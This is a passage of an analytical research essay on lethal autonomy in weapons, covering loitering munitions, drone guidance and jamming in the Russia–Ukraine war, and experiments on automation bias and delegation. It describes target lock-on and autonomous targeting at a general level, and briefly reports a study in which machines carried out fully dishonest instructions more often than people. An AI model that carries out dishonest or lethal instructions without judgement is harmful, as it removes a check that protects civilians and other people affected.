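The Kargu-2 case should therefore not count as confirmed evidence of either lethal autonomy or restraint. If STM's early advertising was accurate, an operator could have selected the autonomous mode, but it is unclear whether Libyan or Turkish personnel controlled the drones or whose permission they needed. The reported targets were convoys and retreating fighters, so autonomous use would have been much closer to what critics fear than a Harpy attack on a radar. The case strongly supports one step of the critics' argument, that outsiders may be unable to tell when a military changes modes.

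### A survey of 24 loitering munitions

To see whether these weapons are typical, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. They included munitions from established producers, eight of them Israeli and four American, and from newer producers such as Turkey, China and Poland. They also looked for munitions that had been used in combat, and added a few that never entered service. They left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed-136, partly because too little was known about their autonomy. Because the selection is broad but not random, its proportions may not hold for all loitering munitions.

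All 24 systems in Bode and Watts's study appeared to have some automated navigation. Manufacturers advertised most of them as requiring a person to approve the target, and a majority reportedly let the operator call off an attack. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects. The main sources were brochures and other material from manufacturers and defence ministries, followed by news reports and social media. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they could not verify the technical claims and do not know whether users turn the autonomous functions on.

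They nevertheless conclude that the munitions they examined appear to have a "latent capability" to find and attack targets without further human action. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because software cannot select a truck unless it can recognise one. Eight of the 24 munitions have recognition software and three others home in on radar signals, which leaves 13 with no documented way to recognise a target. Some of those 13 may have recognition software that their brochures do not mention.

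Advertisements can also make a munition sound more autonomous than it is. The Polish company WB Group offers a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate munition, but only against "selected" targets. Elbit Systems of Israel calls its SkyStriker fully autonomous but says it strikes targets an operator has designated. Both descriptions fit terminal guidance. The Australian company DefendTex, by contrast, promised that its munitions would never attack without a person's authorisation.

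The survey shows more clearly that the targets have changed. The first loitering munitions attacked radars, but since the early 2010s companies have developed many small ones that infantry can carry. Fourteen of the 24 could carry warheads for use against people, and manufacturers advertised 18 for use in towns and cities. This matches only part of the critics' prediction, which was that autonomous attacks would widen from equipment to people. Most of the newer munitions officially keep an operator in the loop, and the survey does not show that autonomous attacks have widened in this way.

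In a post on an ICRC blog, Bode and Watts (2023) argue that loitering munitions are already setting "problematic precedents" for human control and that states need binding rules. Part of their concern is how much ground these weapons can cover. The munitions in their catalogue for use against people and armour have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. At the upper end, a munition could in principle strike anywhere within

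π × 50² ≈ 7,850 square kilometres.

Even a search area covering a small part of that would be a lot for a commander to assess in advance if no operator were watching the video.

Some munitions may need little more engineering to become fully autonomous. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists today". If so, the main barrier is the requirement for an operator's approval. That requirement is hardest to keep where jamming cuts off the operator, as it often does in Ukraine.

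## Drones in the Russia–Ukraine war

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, pilots on both sides flew most small attack drones by hand. Jamming made this difficult, and by 2024 both armies were adding terminal guidance so that a drone could finish its attack after losing contact with the pilot. Since 2025, Ukrainian investigators have recovered Russian drones that appear to choose targets without contact with an operator, and Ukraine has been testing similar weapons. The war is therefore a good test of whether jamming pushes militaries from guidance software to lethal autonomy.

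The most common weapon of this kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with explosives, which a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Ukraine made more than 1.5 million of them in 2024, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In 2024 Ukraine also began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million drones of all types it made that year.

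### How jamming breaks the link

An FPV drone normally needs a radio link in both directions, to carry the pilot's commands out and the video back. A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the same frequencies, so that the receiver can no longer pick out the real signal. The jammer has an advantage because it is often much closer to the drone than the pilot is. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 9 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 300 metres from it, the jammer's signal arrives

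(9,000 / 300)² = 900

times stronger.

CSIS reports that Russian units use small jammers to protect the 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, and large ones to disrupt drones over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a drone's signal can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a truck travelling at 50 km/h covers 28 to 42 metres.

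The size of the jammed area affects how much autonomy a drone needs. A short-range jammer usually cuts the link after the pilot has found the target. At 20 metres per second, a drone crosses the last 300 metres in 15 seconds, and terminal guidance software only has to keep it on course for the target. A long-range jammer may cut the link before the pilot has seen anything to attack. Terminal guidance can't help then, so a commander who still wants to hit moving vehicles has a reason to let the drone search for them itself.

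Jamming makes human control of drones harder, but not impossible. A drone can hold its course until it leaves the jammed area, or another drone can relay the signal. Some drones trail an optical fibre that carries commands and video without radio, so a person can keep control until impact. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, notes that the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance.

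### What the pilot does and what the software does

The VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used targeting systems, divides the work between the pilot and the software. Before each mission, someone enters a PIN to activate the targeting function, so that an enemy can't use it on a captured drone. The pilot then flies to the area. If interference gets bad on the way, the pilot can set the drone to keep its height, speed and direction until the signal improves. The pilot searches the video, identifies a target and activates lock-on, and the software flies the drone into it. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for example towards a tank's thinner armour.

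Image-based lock-on works by comparing pictures. When the pilot marks a truck, the software saves the patch of the image around it. It finds the best match in each new frame and steers to bring that match towards the centre of the picture. The truck looks larger and changes shape in the image as the drone approaches, so the software keeps updating the saved patch. In a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network refines the target's outline. The pilot hands over control by flipping a switch. The module costs about $50 to $100.

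A drone can follow a target without software that recognises what the target is. The guidance in the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing drone, follows contrast and movement without sorting objects into types, according to Bondar. If a pilot locked it on to a school bus by mistake, it would follow the bus. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that narrow, predictable tasks such as terminal guidance are easier to put on large numbers of drones because they need little processing power or memory.

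Terminal guidance has since become common. All the Molniyas in mass production have basic AI functions. A Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 guidance modules to front-line units. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* reported that an FPV drone with The Fourth Law's module had been officially registered. The drone can complete an attack if jamming cuts the link after lock-on. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that The Fourth Law has also merged with a thermal camera maker with the same founder, so one company now makes both the guidance and the sensors.

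Terminal guidance leaves the drone semi-autonomous, but after lock-on, a pilot without a link cannot call off the attack. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover one kilometre, and in that time a civilian may climb out of a targeted truck.

The pilot may also have seen very little to begin with. *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (Мартищенко, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian who praised AI's ability to detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the person may not even see it. Asking a pilot to approve such a square invites automation bias.

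### Hit rates and the cost of a hit

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15% of the time, though highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. According to the study, autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, raises the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, and one or two drones equipped with it can often do what used to take eight or nine.

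If each drone has the same chance *p* of hitting, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1/*p*. If hits rise from 15 in 100 to 75 in 100, that number falls from

1 / 0.15 ≈ 6.7 to 1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.3.

Suppose a drone costs $500 and a guidance module adds $75. The cost per hit is then about

$500 / 0.15 ≈ $3,330 without guidance, and $575 / 0.75 ≈ $770 with it.

At these hit rates, the module would save money at any price below $2,000, which is four times the price of the drone. It also shortens training, since soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in a day or less.

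The hit rates come from interviews. Several people in different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the study does not describe a trial in which crews flew guided and unguided drones against similar targets. Some of the interviewees worked for companies that sell guidance. The figures are also not entirely consistent, since autonomous navigation makes success three to four times as likely according to the study, but going from 15% to 75% is a fivefold improvement.

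It is also unclear whether the percentages count drones lost on the way. An unguided drone may fail because jamming brings it down before it reaches a target, but a pilot can use lock-on only if the drone gets within sight of one. Suppose that 100 guided drones take off, 40 never get within sight of a target, and 75% of the other 60 hit. That makes 45 hits, or 2.2 drones per hit instead of 1.3. If the 70–80% leaves out drones lost on the way, the benefit is real but much smaller than it looks. Skilled pilots also gain less, since someone who already hits 40% of the time goes from 2.5 drones per hit to 1.3.

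Guidance probably saves a lot of drones with a person still choosing the target. This weakens one reason for letting software choose targets too, because if three guided drones in four already hit, perfect software would save only another third of a drone per hit. Letting software choose would have to bring some other benefit, such as finding vehicles where the pilot has no link or allowing one soldier to launch many drones at once.

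### Russian drones that may choose their own targets

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs around $50,000, is a weak candidate for lethal autonomy. An operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" can take over the final approach, which would be terminal guidance. The manufacturer has credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack told Bondar that a human pilot seemed to be flying the Lancet.

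The evidence is better for the V2U, a small Russian drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have communicated with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia, and reportedly ran YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for detecting objects in images.

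Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that nobody was using "killer robots" in Ukraine yet (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). By April 2026, Bondar had concluded, mainly because of the V2U, that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

The word "likely" is about right. A missing modem suggests that nobody was steering the drone, but does not show that it chose its own target. The neural network is stronger evidence, because a drone that only had to fly to given coordinates would have little use for software that detects vehicles. In the most alarming report, seven V2Us left their planned route in May 2025 after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. But the V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have been involved. Most of the technical evidence comes from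 Ukraine, which has an interest in how others see Russian weapons.

If the newer V2Us work as Bondar thinks, they are no longer multi-mode weapons. Without a modem, they cannot be switched back to remote control, so whoever launches one has in effect selected full autonomy. Russia has not published who may launch one or what approval they need.

The best-documented attack came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Ukrainian investigators found that the drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. They said the unencrypted data on the computer included pictures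 of the terrain and code showing which types of object the software had been trained to attack.

According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick out a target such as a propane tank. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, so the people died because of a flying error, not because the software misidentified them. Bondar called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

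Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, and Nvidia confirmed what the computers were. This is much better evidence than the UN panel had for the Kargu-2 in Libya. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of that drone's code comes from Ukrainian experts.

The drone that news reports called fully autonomous is a borderline case, because a person chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. Some cruise missiles have compared camera images with stored pictures of the ground since the 1980s, as AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) points out, and few people would say that such a missile selects its own target. The important question is whether the Molniya's software could attack only the tanks at that station or any propane tank it detected. If it could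 attack any tank, a navigation error might send the drone to a different neighbourhood, where it would attack a tank that nobody had chosen.

It isn't known how often Russia uses such drones, but the autonomous version is probably still a small part of the total. Ukraine says Russia has been testing it in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, while Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. Meduza says that until now both armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to follow targets that operators had chosen.

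The presence of an Nvidia computer in a drone or missile is poor evidence of lethal autonomy. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in August 2026 that it had found an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. But the German company Quantum Systems uses the same computer in reconnaissance drones and insists on leaving final decisions to people.

### Ukraine's tests

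Ukraine may have used autonomous attack drones first. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a claim by the developer of the Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, that the drone had attacked targets without an operator on a small scale.

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, another Ukrainian developer, gave the magazine a fuller account of a different test in 2026. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) retells his account, in which the drones entered an assigned area near Bakhmut, lost contact with their operators, looked for targets and attacked them. Destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found there afterwards. *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (Lrytas, 2026) quotes him as saying that this was a test and that the developers never introduced the technology more widely.

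This is weak evidence that machines attacked people. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology, and in such a heavily contested area another weapon could have destroyed the vehicles and killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also said the test took place about two years earlier, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

If the account is broadly true, it counts partly against the argument about built-in modes. Ukraine had drones that could find and attack targets, was short of soldiers and faced heavy jamming, yet it did not adopt them widely, though it did not abandon the idea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were carrying out tests in Russian-occupied Crimea of AI systems that choose targets independently. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from attacks in these tests. Fedorov's statement is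 the strongest evidence about Ukraine, because he recently ran the defence ministry. Published accounts do not explain who approves the tests or what the drones may attack.

Of the Ukrainian products, ZIR may need the smallest further step to reach full autonomy. It is a computer and camera the size of a bar of soap that fits many types of drone. Its software can recognise infantry, cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks, and lock on to them from a kilometre away. The company told CSIS that it was aiming for full autonomy. Its autopilot already lets users load a mission to find and destroy targets within a set zone without communications. If that works as described, a crew could switch from semi-autonomous to fully autonomous mode by loading such a mission. There is no public record of a unit doing so.

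### What Ukrainians say about keeping a person in control

CSIS found that in 2025 Ukrainian forces still left the decision to attack to people, mainly because the technology was not good enough. Officials wanted as much autonomy as possible wherever it made operations more effective, with people deciding only on attacks. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the requirement for human approval may have rested largely on custom and orders. CSIS also warned that AI models can behave unpredictably in combat and that full autonomy would remain risky unless operators could understand the software's decisions.

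Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, described a five-stage plan that starts with terminal guidance, followed by automatic bombing, automatic targeting, navigation without GPS, and automatic take-off and landing. The company hopes that combining the first three will let a pilot launch a drone, mark a point on a map and leave the rest to the software, in complete radio silence. This product plan is an example of the slippery slope that critics of autonomous weapons warn about.

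Yurii Humenchuk, who heads the arms maker Trident Group, said in 24 Канал's *Это вопрос времени* (June 2026) that Ukraine's medium-range attack drones were still only partly autonomous. He described full autonomy as a matter of time and of the technological race with Russia, not of principle. In September 2026, УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator. Neither statement suggests that Ukraine would hold back from full autonomy once the software worked well.

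Serhii Minaiev, the head of air defence in Zaporizhzhia, sounded more worried. Quoted in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), he called the Russian drones a risk to the whole world because machines were deciding to attack. But he was talking about the enemy's weapons, and Ukraine is testing its own. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) fears that battlefield incentives will "completely push aside human targeting".

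Cost is another reason for restraint. A Jetson Orin sells for several hundred dollars, about as much as an entire early Molniya. Putting a $300 Orin in each of 1.5 million FPV drones would cost $450 million, compared with about $110 million for $75 guidance modules. This restraint may not last. The Fourth Law told CSIS that it had already adapted its object recognition to run on very cheap hardware.

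### Whether full autonomy was a small further step

Guidance software made full autonomy easier to build. A drone with terminal guidance already has a camera, a computer and software that can fly it into a moving object. To attack without an operator, it also has to find its way to an area and recognise a target. Free neural networks and small commercial computers now provide much of this ability. The first reports of Russia's Molniya drones in combat date from May 2024, and Ukraine says Russia was testing an autonomous version two years later. That was quick, but it required a more powerful computer and new software, not just a change of setting.

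Telling friend from enemy remains a separate problem. Terminal guidance avoids it because the pilot has already made that judgement. Recognition software solves only part of it, because labelling a vehicle a "minivan" does not identify who is inside. Russia and Ukraine also use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, and both put out decoys such as inflatable tanks.

If the software recognised trucks perfectly and attacked every one it found, its error rate would still depend on where it was used. Well behind the Russian front line, 95 trucks in 100 might belong to the Russian army, so 5% of the attacks would hit someone else. On a road near the front, where perhaps 20 in 100 are Russian military trucks, 80% of the attacks would hit someone else. The software recognises trucks equally well in both places, so whether it hits the enemy depends mainly on the area the commander chooses.

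This probably helps explain where each side is running its tests. A Russian drone over Zaporizhzhia is unlikely to hit Russian soldiers, and a Ukrainian drone over Crimea is unlikely to hit Ukrainian ones. But civilians live in both places, so choosing the area protects an army's own troops much better than it protects civilians. The problem remains a serious obstacle near the front line and for any army trying to spare civilians. Russia chose a petrol station in a city as a target, and its software did not need to distinguish soldiers from civilians for such an attack.

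## Experiments on how people use automated weapons and delegate to machines

The war in Ukraine shows what two armies did with guidance software, but not what they would have done without it. Experiments allow that comparison because researchers randomly assign people to different machines. Several have tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice, what they ask a machine to do on their behalf, and how they respond to losing a drone. Most participants were students or members of the public, and none were in danger.

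### Giving way to a machine that is guessing

In one simulated drone mission, people regularly changed their minds about whether to kill because a robot disagreed with them, although its advice was random. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran the simulation with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online for *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. The robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. Each person did this 12 times without learning which answers were right.

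The robot had told everyone at the start that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with participants, they still reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the laboratory and 67% online. They changed their firing decisions at similar rates. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% for first answers to 54% for final answers after a disagreement. Online, it fell from 65% to 41%.

The laboratory participants did keep some of their own judgement. If they had reversed 58% of their answers regardless of whether those answers were right, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been about

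0.72 × 0.42 + 0.28 × 0.58 ≈ 46%.

Participants did better than this because they were more likely to stick with a correct answer. In both experiments, they were also less willing to give up an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests they took the simulated killing seriously. The robot's appearance made little difference. The machine persuaded people in 65% of disagreements even when it showed its advice only in a text box, which is closer to a military display than a talking humanoid is.

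Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying targets. Participants had to remember a symbol, and on average they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. An operator studying live video of a truck would usually have more evidence. The task is closer to that of a drone pilot who has to approve a square around something too distant to see clearly.

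In these experiments, people overruled the robot in at least a third of disagreements, and in fully autonomous mode nobody would have done so. Switching a weapon with several modes from semi-autonomous to autonomous fire therefore removes a real check, even when operators are badly informed. But the check is weaker than a rule requiring human approval implies, and a commander who sees operators nearly always agree with the software may decide that asking them wastes time.

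### Experience and skill

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch their answers.

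People switched 23% of the time. This looks much lower than the rates in Holbrook's experiments, but it includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant. Random advice disagrees about half the time. If almost nobody abandoned an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, people switched in roughly

0.23 / 0.5 = 46%

of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to switch their answer on an AI's advice. They combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for moderate scores and 16% at the top. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest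 and few participants were real experts. Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both of the questions about AI correctly.

Switching was sometimes reasonable. On average, participants got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone that unsure has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively. People with perfect practice scores switched 18% of the time on an AI's advice, compared with more than 25% for people who got every practice round wrong.

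Future officers deferred to the adviser less often than young members of the public did. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper's summary tables give switching rates of 14% for the cadets and 23% for the public, while its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%. On either set of figures, the cadets switched about 60% as often as the public. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in training, while this made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

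Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it, since the cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group, and so had less reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The study is decent evidence that young officers are not unusually deferential to machines, but weaker evidence that their training made them less deferential.

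Ten short rounds also leave out one of the main causes of misplaced trust. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from misplaced trust when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A cadet taking a 12-minute survey has no time to become complacent, as a Patriot crew could after watching its software work correctly for weeks.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example, saying that its crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner as civilian. Aegis could not make that identification, but the crew did overlook its correct reading of the airliner's altitude.

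### A missile display without a recommendation

Designers can reduce automation bias by having the computer recommend less. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain considered this for the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator would be able to redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, such as an air defence launcher that had just started transmitting, the operator would have to decide quickly which missile to divert.

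One experiment tested 64 engineering students who had passed a quiz after about an hour and a half of training. Each student worked from a printed table of missiles and targets, once with symbols ranking the computer's preferred choices and once without. For half the students, the ranking was wrong because the computer could not take an intelligence report into account.

The ranking made decisions significantly faster but no more accurate overall. Students made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Some of those mistakes may have come from a harder problem, since these students had to combine the table with the intelligence report. Cummings and Guerlain say the test does not establish cause and effect.

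The experiment used a ten-level scale of automation. At level 1 the computer gives no help, at level 5 it acts if a person approves, at level 6 it gives a person limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts regardless of human input. Levels 5 and 6 look like the semi-autonomous and supervised autonomous modes of a weapon. But the computer in this experiment helped choose a missile for a target the operator had already received, so even level 10 would not necessarily have let it choose whom to attack.

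After the experiment, the designers planned for the next prototype to automatically list the missiles that could reach the target but leave the choice among them entirely to the operator. This is a small example of people limiting automation in a weapon's controls because of evidence that it could mislead users. The decision was provisional, as the designers intended to reconsider adding recommendations after more tests.

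### Giving a machine a goal

Automation bias concerns advice that a person can still reject. In autonomous mode, the person instead gives instructions and lets the machine act. The best-known experiments on how such delegation changes people's behaviour were about cheating, not weapons. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants could profit from dishonesty in tasks they delegated to machines.

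*Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, an earlier version of the research, found that people asked for more cheating when they could instruct a machine through training examples or a broad goal than when they had to give explicit instructions. Suppose someone earns more money for reporting a higher die roll. They could tell the machine to report a six whatever the die shows. They could also train it on examples in which the reports are too high, or tell it to put profit ahead of accuracy. The last two methods also lead to false reports, but the person never has to ask for one outright.

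Cheating rose both when people chose to delegate to a machine and when they had to, so self-selection cannot fully explain the increase. Dishonest people might be more likely to delegate when given the choice, just as an army that already wants lethal autonomy might buy weapons that offer it.

An order to destroy one particular truck resembles the explicit instruction, while an order to destroy hostile vehicles in a valley is closer to setting a goal. If the same psychology applied, a commander might accept attacks under a broad target profile that they would hesitate to order one by one. But this is only an analogy. The participants could earn money by lying, whereas a commander may sincerely believe the profile is lawful, and may have to answer for the result to a superior or a court.

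Replacing a human subordinate with a machine can remove another safeguard. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, machines were often more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a truck that looks civilian, but a robot will hold fire only if someone has designed it to and it recognises the situation.

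### Sending a drone and losing one

Uncrewed weapons could also lead to more fighting without changing who chooses the targets. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied a later stage of a crisis, after one side has shot down the other's aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each playing American military planners. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional country destroyed an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams had lost a Predator drone, and three had lost a crewed aircraft with four people aboard.

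None of the drone teams recommended military strikes in retaliation, while all three of the other teams did. Seven teams is a small number, but the split is unlikely to be luck. There are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. If the same three teams would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that all of them happened to get the crewed aircraft was

1 / 35 ≈ 3%.

The discussions help explain the result. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one drone team concluded, and some players joked about the loss. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams proposed measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts and a show of force, but they thought strikes would risk too much for the sake of a machine.

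Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US officers using a similar scenario. They too favoured milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

Commanders can be willing to risk drones and still show this restraint because sending an aircraft and retaliating for its loss are separate decisions. When nobody is aboard, a commander risks less by sending the aircraft and loses less if it is shot down, so sending it and choosing not to retaliate are both easier.

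The overall effect on a crisis depends on how many more flights there are. The expected number of retaliatory strikes is the number of flights, times the chance of losing an aircraft on each, times the chance that a loss leads to a strike. With invented figures, ten crewed flights might give

10 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4,

and a hundred drone flights

100 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Losing a drone in this example is far less dangerous than losing a crew, but enough drones are lost to make retaliation slightly more likely overall. With fifty drone flights, the figure would be only 0.25. In the example, drones are more likely to be lost because rivals may feel freer to shoot at them, as Lin-Greenberg found in another wargame.

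The aircraft was already in the air when the seven games began, so they did not test whether people send drones more readily than crewed aircraft. On that question, Lin-Greenberg relies on earlier research, which found more support among US presidents, officials and the public for deploying drones than crewed aircraft. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) describes exceptions among teams that had to choose between a B-2 bomber and a similar uncrewed one. Some chose the crewed bomber because risking a crew showed "skin in the game", and many wanted to send both.

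Lin-Greenberg's games compared crewed aircraft with remotely controlled ones, so they provide evidence about the barrier to using force but very little about lethal autonomy. RAND, an American research organisation, has studied autonomous weapons more directly. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules of a commercial tabletop game to see how remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles would perform in combat between company-sized American and Russian forces. The researchers supplied the rules and the statistics for each engagement, so the outcome would depend heavily on their assumptions. Good performance in the game also would not show that a real commander would select the autonomous mode.

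After a separate RAND wargame on deterrence, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* that researchers examine whether new weapons and new ways of using them could escalate a conflict, and play through more scenarios. Lin-Greenberg's results cannot fill that gap. People may be calm about losing an autonomous drone, but that does not show how they would react if an enemy's drone killed their soldiers and the enemy blamed its software.

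### What officers trust and what they might approve

Officers who may one day have to authorise autonomous weapons seem to prefer machines that leave people some control. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of the US Army using AI in a large war against a peer adversary. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the machine's purpose, precision and level of autonomy, and the number of civilians killed. The officers then rated their trust in the machine.

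The officers trusted AI more when it was not fully autonomous, and more for gathering intelligence than for strikes. They also trusted more precise systems more. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise, a gap of a little under half a step on the five-point scale the officers used. International regulation also increased their trust.

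This is some evidence of a barrier to lethal autonomy among senior officers, but Lushenko warned in an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), that officers can approve AI-enhanced systems without trusting them. An officer may distrust a robot's autonomous mode and still allow it because a unit is about to be overrun. The survey asked about a fictional war, in which refusing had no consequences. Lushenko also cites research in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops on the ground were under fire, so danger does not always make people favour uncrewed systems.

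Resistance to autonomous weapons may also fall as the machines improve. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether respondents thought the weapons made more mistakes than human-operated ones. Buyers of the Super aEgis II sentry gun asked for a human check because they too worried about mistakes.

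In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military*, Biester (2025) measured how much young adults trusted a military AI system described as either making recommendations to a human commander or engaging a target independently. Because only autonomy varied, the study isolates its effect better than a survey that changes nine features at once. But participants judged a system that someone else had configured, so we can't tell from their answers which setting they would have chosen.

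### A test in which people choose the mode

None of the studies described here let participants choose a weapon's mode. The closest are the cheating experiments in which people could decide whether to delegate, but those did not involve weapons. Since operators of multi-mode robots choose the mode, the most direct test would give trained soldiers that choice.

Such an experiment could use a simulator of the armed robot guarding a road. Crews would play a series of missions and lose points both for letting attackers through and for hitting civilians. Half the crews, chosen at random, would get a robot with a supervised autonomous mode already on the control screen. The other half would get only the remote-controlled and semi-autonomous modes, but could apply for the autonomous software and receive it one mission later. Since both groups could use autonomous fire, the experiment would measure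 how much difference it makes to have the mode built in.

The main result would be the share of crews in each group that had let the robot attack people by the final mission. The researchers would also record when crews switched modes and whether they switched back. To test the effect of pressure, they could jam the radio or send more targets in some missions. They could model this on *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, in which Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the deadlines towards the end of a missile-planning task to see whether people would rely more on automation.

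A second random division of the crews could separate the effect of the approval barrier from that of the use barrier. Some crews would be free to select the autonomous mode themselves, while others would have to ask an officer, who would also be a participant and would see only what the crew reported. Approval would be the main barrier if crews asked often and officers usually refused, but a formality if officers agreed to nearly every request.

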